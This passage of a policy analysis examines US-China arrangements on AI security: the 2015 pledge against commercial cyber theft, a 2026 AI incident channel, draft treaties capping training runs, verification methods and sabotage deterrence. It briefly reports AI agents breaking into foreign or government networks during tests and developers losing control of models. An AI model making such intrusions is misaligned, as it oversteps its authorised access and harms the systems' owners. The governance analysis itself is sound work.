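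States could more easily adapt the directory of officials to contact about serious cyber incidents, which the 2015 report recommended and the UN opened in 2024. The directory connects governments, so a company that discovers its agent in a foreign system cannot use it directly. If governments asked AI developers in their countries to report such intrusions to them, the contact officials could warn their foreign counterparts the same day, rather than leaving the warning to wait in an inbox for tip-offs.

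## What the United States and China have promised each other

UN norms do not prohibit most espionage, but in September 2015 the United States and China promised each other not to steal trade secrets by hacking to help their own companies. Private investigators could partly check whether the two governments kept this promise. In September 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. This agreement does not restrict either government's conduct, and it contains no promise about stealing AI models.

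### The commitment of 2015

Xi Jinping and President Obama announced on 25 September 2015, during Xi's state visit to Washington, that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". The promise covered trade secrets and other confidential business information, but only where the theft was intended to give an advantage to "companies or commercial sectors". It was a political commitment, not part of a treaty. The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help against cybercrime, to hold ministerial talks twice a year and to set up a hotline for problems with those requests. G20 leaders endorsed the same principle on commercial theft two months later.

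Because of the condition about intent, the promise did not cover ordinary espionage, an exception Washington wanted as much as Beijing did. Earlier that year, the US government had discovered that hackers had copied the personnel records of about 21.5 million people. American officials suspected China, but the records were useful for identifying and recruiting spies, not for selling products, so a theft like that would not have broken the promise.

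### Fewer break-ins, then more

The security company FireEye tracked 72 hacking groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. In June 2016 it reported that the number of networks they had compromised fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. But the decline was under way by mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. Theft also continued afterwards. CrowdStrike, another security company, detected intrusions at seven American technology and pharmaceutical firms in the weeks after the announcement, the first on the next day.

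The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The following month US prosecutors charged two Chinese men with working with China's Ministry of State Security to hack dozens of companies. The Chinese government denied the accusation.

American pressure is one explanation for the fall. Prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking in May 2014, and the Obama administration signalled before the summit that it was preparing sanctions. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption, which would have discouraged officers from hacking companies for private profit even without American pressure. The work may also have moved from military units to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were better at hiding. If the groups had halved their break-ins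 and each break-in had become a fifth as likely to be detected, FireEye's count would have dropped by 90%.

The later rise is just as hard to interpret. The trade war that began in 2018 gave China less reason to keep a promise it had made in order to avoid sanctions, but theft may also have risen because the intelligence services had adjusted to their reorganisation. The timing suggests that the threat of punishment did more than the promise. At best, the two together seem to have reduced theft for a couple of years.

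### Whether it covers model weights

The first Trump administration and China reaffirmed the 2015 commitment in October 2017, and neither government appears to have formally withdrawn it. A frontier model's unreleased weights would easily count as a trade secret. But the same weights can improve both a company's chatbot and an army's cyber operations, and the commitment applies only to the commercial purpose. The table applies the commitment's wording to several cases.

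| What happens | Does the 2015 commitment forbid it? |
|---|---|
| A state hacks a laboratory and gives the weights to a commercial AI company | Yes |
| A state hacks a laboratory and gives the weights to its army | No |
| The army gets the weights first and a company gets them later | Only if officials intended the company to benefit |
| A company hires hackers without official help | No |
| A company distils a model through fraudulent accounts | Doubtful, and only if the government knowingly supports it |
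| A bribed employee carries the weights out on a disk | Doubtful, because the theft may not be "cyber-enabled" |
| A state corrupts a model or shuts down a data centre | No, because sabotage is not theft |

A government accused of stealing model weights could always answer that it wanted them for national security. The United States has made this answer more plausible by describing frontier AI as a strategic asset, since intelligence services traditionally try to steal such assets. The victim would have to show what the thief intended, and the best evidence, such as a Chinese company releasing a suspiciously similar model, might take months to appear.

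The commitment does not fit distillation any better. The American agencies' September advisory alleged only that Beijing was probably aware of the copying. Being aware of copying is different from knowingly supporting it, so the allegation does not establish a breach even if it is true.

### The road to the incident channel

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks lapsed when the U.S. administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

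*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on creating an incident channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's September visit to Washington. Both governments announced the channel at the end of the visit, in separate statements. The table compares their passages on AI, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes in full.

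| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agreed on their establishment |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

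The two governments' statements differ slightly. The White House also announced that both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese government used "AI" in its statement. An official who took "super intelligence" literally might think the channel was only for the most advanced systems, even though an ordinary coding agent can also break into a foreign network.

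Neither statement defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one or obliges anyone to reply. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report and what each side would tell the other.

Asia Times (2026) had expected intellectual property protection to be near the top of the summit's agenda, alongside the risks of frontier models. But the passages on AI contain no promise to refrain from stealing weights, distilling models, tampering with them or attacking data centres, and they do not mention the 2015 commitment. Officials may have raised these subjects privately. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", but American policy since June has been to guard more closely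 against China.

### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. A week earlier, Bessent had said in a speech that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A day before the summit opened, the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

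Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He counted this among the main achievements of the trip (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, also quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

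This goes further than the Lima understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent's two phrases differ in scope. The first applies to any military decision, while the second would let a drone choose its own targets in an action not considered major. "Involved" is also a weak word, since it covers an officer who approves a machine's recommendation after a few seconds. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that a week later neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because a foreign observer who sees a missile launch cannot tell whether a person or a program ordered it.

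The understanding has some bearing on AI security, because a person who reviews a model's recommendations may notice that someone has tampered with the model. It leaves the incident channel as vague as before. It also did not slow the competition over chips, since the American rule against renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies took effect on 19 November, the day the summit ended.

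### Is a channel worth having?

Supporters of the channel do not expect the two governments to trust each other. Xiao Qian, who helps run a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks the two countries should cooperate on practical matters while they compete. She found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks while incidents multiplied. In Washington, the Center for American Progress argued before the September talks that recent incidents with rogue AI made it urgent to discuss losing control, despite the lack of trust. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal relationship, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

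Other analysts expect little joint action. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. An earlier analysis in China-US Focus warned that even matching statements by the two governments would be hard to verify or enforce.

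These views are compatible. Kreps is sceptical about joint action such as slowing development, whereas a channel only requires one government to tell the other something. A more important objection is that Washington and Beijing may not use the channel when they need it. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, answer with the example of the two armed forces' regular talks on safety at sea, which began in 1998. They conclude that such talks can survive if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. Such arrangements are still fragile. China suspended the maritime talks in August 2022 in protest at a visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the US House of Representatives, and they did not resume until 2024. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from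 his American counterpart.

### What a warning can do without trust

Some warnings are useful because the recipient can check them. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's network during a test. If the US government passes on the time of the break-in, the server's address and the flaw the agent used, the hospital can confirm the break-in in its own logs and fix the flaw. The hospital does not have to trust what the US government says about its intentions, and nobody has to inspect an American laboratory.

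A warning can also keep an accident from looking like an attack, but only if it reveals something an attacker would want to keep secret. Any government caught spying could claim that a rogue agent was responsible. A government that had ordered the intrusion would be much less willing to reveal how its hackers got in, because it would lose the access. Suppose Chinese officials at first think an intrusion is equally likely to be deliberate or accidental, and that a detailed disclosure would follow 80% of accidents but only 10% of deliberate attacks. Receiving one should then lower their estimate that the intrusion was deliberate from 50% to about 11%. A bare denial should not change their estimate, because a government would send one in either case.

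*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations, describes a channel of this limited kind. It would be voluntary, carry only technical information and stay in routine use between emergencies. It would cover malfunctions, loss of control, misuse by non-state groups and theft by third parties, and leave clearly hostile acts by either state to other channels. The exclusion is sensible, since neither government will report its own spies. But a victim often does not know at first whether a state was responsible, so officials would need to be able to ask about an intrusion before that is established.

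Such a channel could help to protect model weights only against theft by third parties. If a criminal gang stole a model that was good at hacking, both countries would be potential targets and would want to find the copies. But the United States would hesitate to tell China that the weights were for sale, because Chinese intelligence might buy them. Warning China about what the model could do, without revealing where the copies were, would be less risky but also less useful.

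The channel also depends on what governments know, and a company could choose not to tell them about a breach. If OpenAI's agent had broken into a Chinese portal instead of the Medicare one, an official with a direct line to Beijing would have had nothing to report until OpenAI noticed the breach and chose to tell Washington.

### Signs that it works

A lack of alerts would be poor evidence, because it could mean that nothing had happened or that nobody had used the channel. Named offices on each side and regular test messages would at least show that the channel exists in practice. The two governments could also publish a yearly count of alerts and replies, without details, which would reveal little to spies.

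Better evidence of whether the channel works would come from comparing the dates of alerts and public disclosures. American developers have begun to publish accounts of their agents' intrusions. For an intrusion involving a Chinese system, the channel would have worked if Beijing had heard about it there weeks before the account was published, and failed if Chinese officials learned of it from the news, whatever the two governments said about their dialogue. Alerts would also have to travel in both directions, because if the channel carried only American disclosures, Congress would soon think the United States was giving China intelligence without getting any in return.

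The 2015 commitment was easier to check because investigators could count break-ins and argue about whether the number had fallen. To judge whether the channel works, outsiders would need the governments or the companies to disclose at least some of the incidents, and would have to see whether each side still answered messages during a dispute over Taiwan or chips.

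## Draft treaties to limit advanced AI

Two groups of researchers published draft treaties in 2025 that would limit what the US and China may build, which the US–China incident channel does not do. Neither draft is a government proposal, and the group behind the stricter one acknowledges that the political will for it does not yet exist. Under either draft, the limits would be hard to maintain if spies could steal the models they cover, but a laboratory secure enough to keep out every spy would also be hard for foreign inspectors to check.

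### A ban on large training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop anyone from building superintelligence until they can do so safely, which might take decades. The paper uses "superintelligence" in its older sense of AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, not as the US government's new name for AI in general. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), believe that such a system could cause human extinction.

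The draft prohibits any training run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, which would have exceeded the limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side could refuse. People could keep using models trained before the agreement but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

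The coalition would track chips to enforce these limits. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. The table shows how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the limits, and by when Scher and colleagues expect authorities to have found the clusters.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^22 operations | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Found and registered by |
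|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Under 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

Hidden chips are the main weakness. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Someone who assembled 1,000 of these in an undeclared building could pass the prohibited threshold in 12 days.

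The draft also bans research that would make training much more efficient, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. Countries would have to set up secure ways to report and contain accidental discoveries. But none of the draft's articles on training, chips or research requires anyone to protect model weights from theft. Better security for AI projects appears only in a list of preparatory steps, as a way to keep models from third parties such as terrorists and rogue states.

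### A treaty that would audit security

The other draft, in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), puts security in the treaty itself. It would let companies develop powerful models if they pass audits. The treaty would apply to civilian and military models above a computing threshold set by national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models. The thresholds in the proposals the paper reviewed ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a factor of 10,000.

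The institutes or other public bodies would test each model at intervals during development, possibly with access to its weights. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government concerned would have to make the developer pause. Auditors would also examine the developer's information security and governance, including whether staff take safety seriously. Accredited private firms could do these audits.

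Scholefield and colleagues warn that a thief could train a stolen model to be more dangerous. They note that American nuclear power plants already undergo cybersecurity inspections, so similar checks on AI developers could begin soon. But their draft treaty does not specify how much protection is enough. Auditors could apply very different standards unless the parties adopted a benchmark such as RAND's security levels.

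They draw on a study suggesting that security audits are less likely than model tests to require sensitive information. This may be true of ordinary controls, such as multifactor login, but it is doubtful for defences against a foreign state. An intelligence service would learn a great deal from a list of a laboratory's weak points, and a private auditor may not know that service's current methods.

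### Why theft defeats a limit on training

A large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of specialised chips, and a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses about as much electricity as a small city. Copying the weights of a finished model requires no training. A government that had promised not to train a powerful model could therefore steal one and still pass every inspection of its training runs, and the victim might not notice the theft.

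A halt would also make stolen models valuable for longer, because a stolen model would stay near the frontier for as long as the treaty kept anyone from training a better one.

Theft would undermine a conditional treaty too. Suppose an institute tests a partly trained model, finds that it could help design a biological weapon, and has the company pause its development. The weights are still on the company's servers. A thief who copies them can continue training the model or use it as it is, and the institute has no authority over the copy.

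The limit on further training gives only partial protection. Someone who stole a model and had 16 H100s, too few to require monitoring under MIRI's draft, could carry out 10^23 operations in about 73 days. Removing a model's safeguards usually takes far less computation than that.

Security matters even more for an agreement that limits how people use a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that the most promising way to monitor all use of a model is to keep its weights in a few monitored locations. Security at those locations would have to work against insiders, including the developer, which might secretly copy its own model to an unmonitored site.

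Most discussions of AI security treat the company as the defender. Under a treaty, a foreign government would also suspect the company and its home state, and would need independent evidence that they had not moved the model weights.

### Open weights and scarce chips

Securing a model's weights matters much less if they are already public. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025, many of them openly released. They accept that no treaty could stop people from using these, and aim only to prevent large modifications. New models permitted under their draft would mostly be trained with less computation than the existing open ones, so stealing them might gain little. Security would matter mainly for unpublished models trained before the agreement. These could leave a serious gap if the best closed models are still much better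 at hacking than any open one, as they are now.

A shortage of chips would limit what a thief could do with a stolen model, but would not necessarily stop the thief from running it. Sixteen H100s have a total of 1,280 gigabytes of memory, more than enough for a trillion-weight model compressed to 500 gigabytes, so a stolen copy could run on a cluster small enough to avoid monitoring. That cluster could support a team of hackers, but not a national AI service or a large automated research programme.

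A state would have more room to cheat because it could run a stolen model in its declared data centres. Inspectors there can distinguish training a model from running one fairly easily, because training needs much faster connections between chips. They would find it harder to tell which model is running and what it is doing. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so monitoring their use was less urgent. That judgement becomes less reliable as models take on more AI research.

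A cap on new training can therefore still work if some model weights are stolen, particularly where similar weights are already public, but a limit on what models may do cannot work if unmonitored copies are in circulation.

### Inspectors as a security risk

Secrets could leak through any access given to inspectors. Under MIRI's draft, a developer seeking approval for a training run would have to disclose all of its code and data. The coalition's technical body could also demand copies of the model during and after training. The body would have to maintain strong security, and inspectors would be barred from taking data or storage devices out of the building, but they could still memorise a useful technique.

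The draft also requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Read literally, this could give Chinese officials an American company's training code. Scher and colleagues probably did not intend this, since another clause calls for protection against copying and unauthorised disclosure. The code would also probably contain few secrets, because approved runs may use only techniques on a shared list. Even so, the body would hold copies of many models, which spies would want, and a register of where every large cluster is, which saboteurs would want.

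Another conflict comes from Cold War treaties, whose parties agreed not to interfere with each other's "national technical means" of verification. In the 1970s this chiefly meant satellites, but MIRI's draft repeats the promise and includes cyber capabilities in the definition. A company that kept Chinese government hackers out of its network might then be accused of obstructing verification. Negotiators would have to make clear that ordinary cyber defence is allowed, and decide what to do about shielded rooms and encrypted chips, which can conceal violations as well as protect secrets.

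Scholefield and colleagues suggest that national institutes would probably have to recognise one another's test results, because an institute may be able to test only its own country's models in depth. This would reduce the risk of theft by keeping foreign officials away from the weights. But it would also raise the risk of undetected cheating, because the United States would have to trust a Chinese government body's results for Chinese models, and China would have to trust an American body's results for American ones.

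Governments could reduce the conflict by planning AI data centres with inspection in mind. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends building them away from other data centres and sensitive military sites, so that inspectors would see fewer unrelated secrets.

### Checking without seeing everything

The simplest verification methods are the most usable. Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial records as the most feasible, followed by satellites and other remote sensing, then inspections, and finally checks built into chips. Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and measure power use. They can also restrict the connections between chips so that a cluster can run models but not train large ones. If states needed an agreement soon, they would have to rely heavily on such low-tech methods.

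Chips that report on their own use could eventually reduce the need for visitors. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop such chips that could withstand a competent state that feared getting caught. They knew of no significant progress since. Manufacturing enough new chips would take longer, though they thought retrofitting existing ones might be possible in one to two years.

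A mutually trusted data centre would address the fear of spying more directly. Both governments would examine the hardware in a small facility and guard the facility together. The operator of a large data centre would record every job its chips performed, and inspectors would rerun a random selection of those jobs in the trusted facility. The governments would learn only whether the results matched the recorded ones. If 1% of the recorded jobs were false, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one false job.

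Inspectors can detect a false record by rerunning the job, but they cannot detect hidden chips this way. Rounding can also make the same job give slightly different results on different hardware, so inspectors would have to allow small discrepancies that a cheat might exploit. No two rival states are known to operate a facility for such reruns, and each would need to be convinced that the other had not tampered with the chips.

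Cryptography might let a developer prove one agreed fact without revealing anything else. With a zero-knowledge proof, for example, a company could show that a training run stayed below 10^24 operations without disclosing its data. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) found that such proofs still required enormous amounts of extra computation in early 2025 and did not hide a model's architecture. It considered confidential computing more suitable for treaties. A chip with this feature can sign a statement identifying the program it ran, but a party suspected of cheating owns the chip and can take it apart in a laboratory.

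| Method | What it would show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade records, satellites and power data | Where large clusters are | Usable now | Small clusters are easy to miss |
| Inspectors and cameras | How many chips there are and broadly how people use them | Usable now | Inspectors may learn secrets |
| Reruns in a trusted data centre | Whether declared jobs are genuine | Untested between rivals | Undeclared chips escape the check |
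| Confidential computing | Which program a chip ran | On sale, but not secure enough against the chip's owner | Physical tampering |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | One agreed fact | Far too costly in early 2025 | The model's architecture is exposed |
| Tamper-resistant checks in chips | How a chip is being used | Two to five years of development | Existing chips need retrofitting or replacement |

### What nuclear and chemical inspection suggests

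The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, monitors more than 700 facilities using about 1,400 cameras and over 23,000 seals. Its staff must keep industrial secrets confidential. States that distrust one another have accepted this permanent monitoring of valuable commercial sites. But inspectors could not detect the theft of an AI model the way they can detect stolen uranium, by weighing what is left, because copying a model leaves the original in place.

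Foreign inspectors could monitor a limit on the data leaving an AI facility instead of inspecting the inside. The 1987 US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles similarly allowed inspectors to stay at the gates of certain former missile factories for up to 13 years. They weighed, and sometimes x-rayed, vehicles large enough to carry a missile, but did not enter the factories. A limit on outgoing data would make the model harder to steal and help assure the other side that nobody was sending a copy to a secret site.

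The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site. MIRI's draft includes a similar right, with access required within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the United States and China would both have to approve each inspection, so either could veto one on its own territory. Inspections are harder to block under the chemical treaty, because its executive council can stop one only by a three-quarters vote, and the country facing inspection has no vote. That country can protect unrelated secrets, for instance by covering equipment. Yet no country is known to have demanded such an inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997, so even a strong inspection right may go unused.

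The fear that inspectors will spy has some basis. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Governments have also been slow to adopt devices that reveal only an agreed fact. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on equipment to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing secret details, but they never put it into regular use. AI models change much faster than warheads, so governments that want such tools would need to start developing them well before they sign a treaty.

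### Could security replace a treaty?

Some people would rather make a treaty unnecessary by racing ahead in AI while slowing opponents. Scher and colleagues describe this strategy and cite 2024 essays by Dario Amodei and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. If adversaries can neither steal the best models nor buy the chips to train their own, the leading country keeps its lead and can use some of it to make AI safe. That country can start immediately, without trusting a rival's promises or admitting a rival's inspectors.

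This position is strongest if the main danger is that a hostile government obtains powerful AI. It does much less to prevent what most worries Scher and colleagues, a developer losing control of its own model. The leading country could slow its own companies by law, but only while it kept its lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Better security might lengthen that period.

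Export controls delay a rival more than they stop it. If they leave the rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power, and the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, the rival can match the leader's present model in about 2.1 years (3^2.1 ≈ 10). Keeping algorithmic insights secret would lengthen the delay, though the rival's researchers would also make their own discoveries.

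Scher and colleagues expect that if the US and China halted AI development without global enforcement, the next closest developer would catch up within a couple of years. Their draft treaty therefore includes export controls, under which members would by default refuse to sell AI chips to non-members. Security and export controls could give countries time to negotiate a treaty, but the treaty would still need both.

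### Deterrence by sabotage

Another alternative relies on AI projects remaining vulnerable to sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before letting the rival turn an AI lead into lasting dominance. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Neither side has much reason to begin such a project if it expects the other to wreck it. The sabotage could include cyberattacks on data centres or physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure, according to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*.

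This arrangement is attractive because it does not require states to agree to anything. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a similar arrangement and says it may arise by default. However, it is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it.

A laboratory that met RAND's highest security standard would be hard to spy on or infect with malicious code. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest solely on the threat of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable. The period before such defences were complete could also be dangerous, because a government that expected to lose its chance of quiet sabotage within six months would have a reason to act at once.

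Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can answer that a large data centre will always be exposed to a physical strike, however good its software is. Iran's drone attacks on Amazon's facilities showed how much damage a strike can do. They recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and make them more transparent. They also want to keep model weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Moderate security fits this plan, since it could stop criminals while leaving a major power some chance of getting in.

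But if Chinese saboteurs can enter a laboratory's network, Chinese thieves may be able to as well. If China copied a finished model before disabling the data centre, it would gain the advantage that deterrence was supposed to deny both sides. A laboratory could try to guard its weights closely while leaving its power supply open to sabotage, but cutting the power would not destroy a model that already existed.

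Other critics doubt that the threat would work even against weakly defended projects. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that a nuclear attack is a clear red line, whereas AI development has no equally obvious point at which a rival should respond. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* finds that the current proposal does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat. A threat to bomb a nuclear power's territory over an ambiguous training run is hard to believe. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that states will probably threaten sabotage anyway and that the right measures could make those threats stabilising.

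MIRI's draft treaty would set a clearer red line, a limit of 10^24 operations. It would also allow sabotage as a last resort. After sanctions and other pressure, a member could use cyberattacks, seize chips or carry out military strikes to stop a forbidden project, provided it publicly stated what would lead it to end these actions. The draft would gather chips into declared sites, partly to make them easier to disable. A country that made those sites impregnable would therefore weaken both the treaty's enforcement and deterrence outside it.

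Scher and colleagues mention, but do not adopt, a substitute for military force in which the United States and China would install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chip clusters. Each country could still threaten the other's clusters without needing an air strike, but a hacker who gained control of the switches could disable much of a country's AI.
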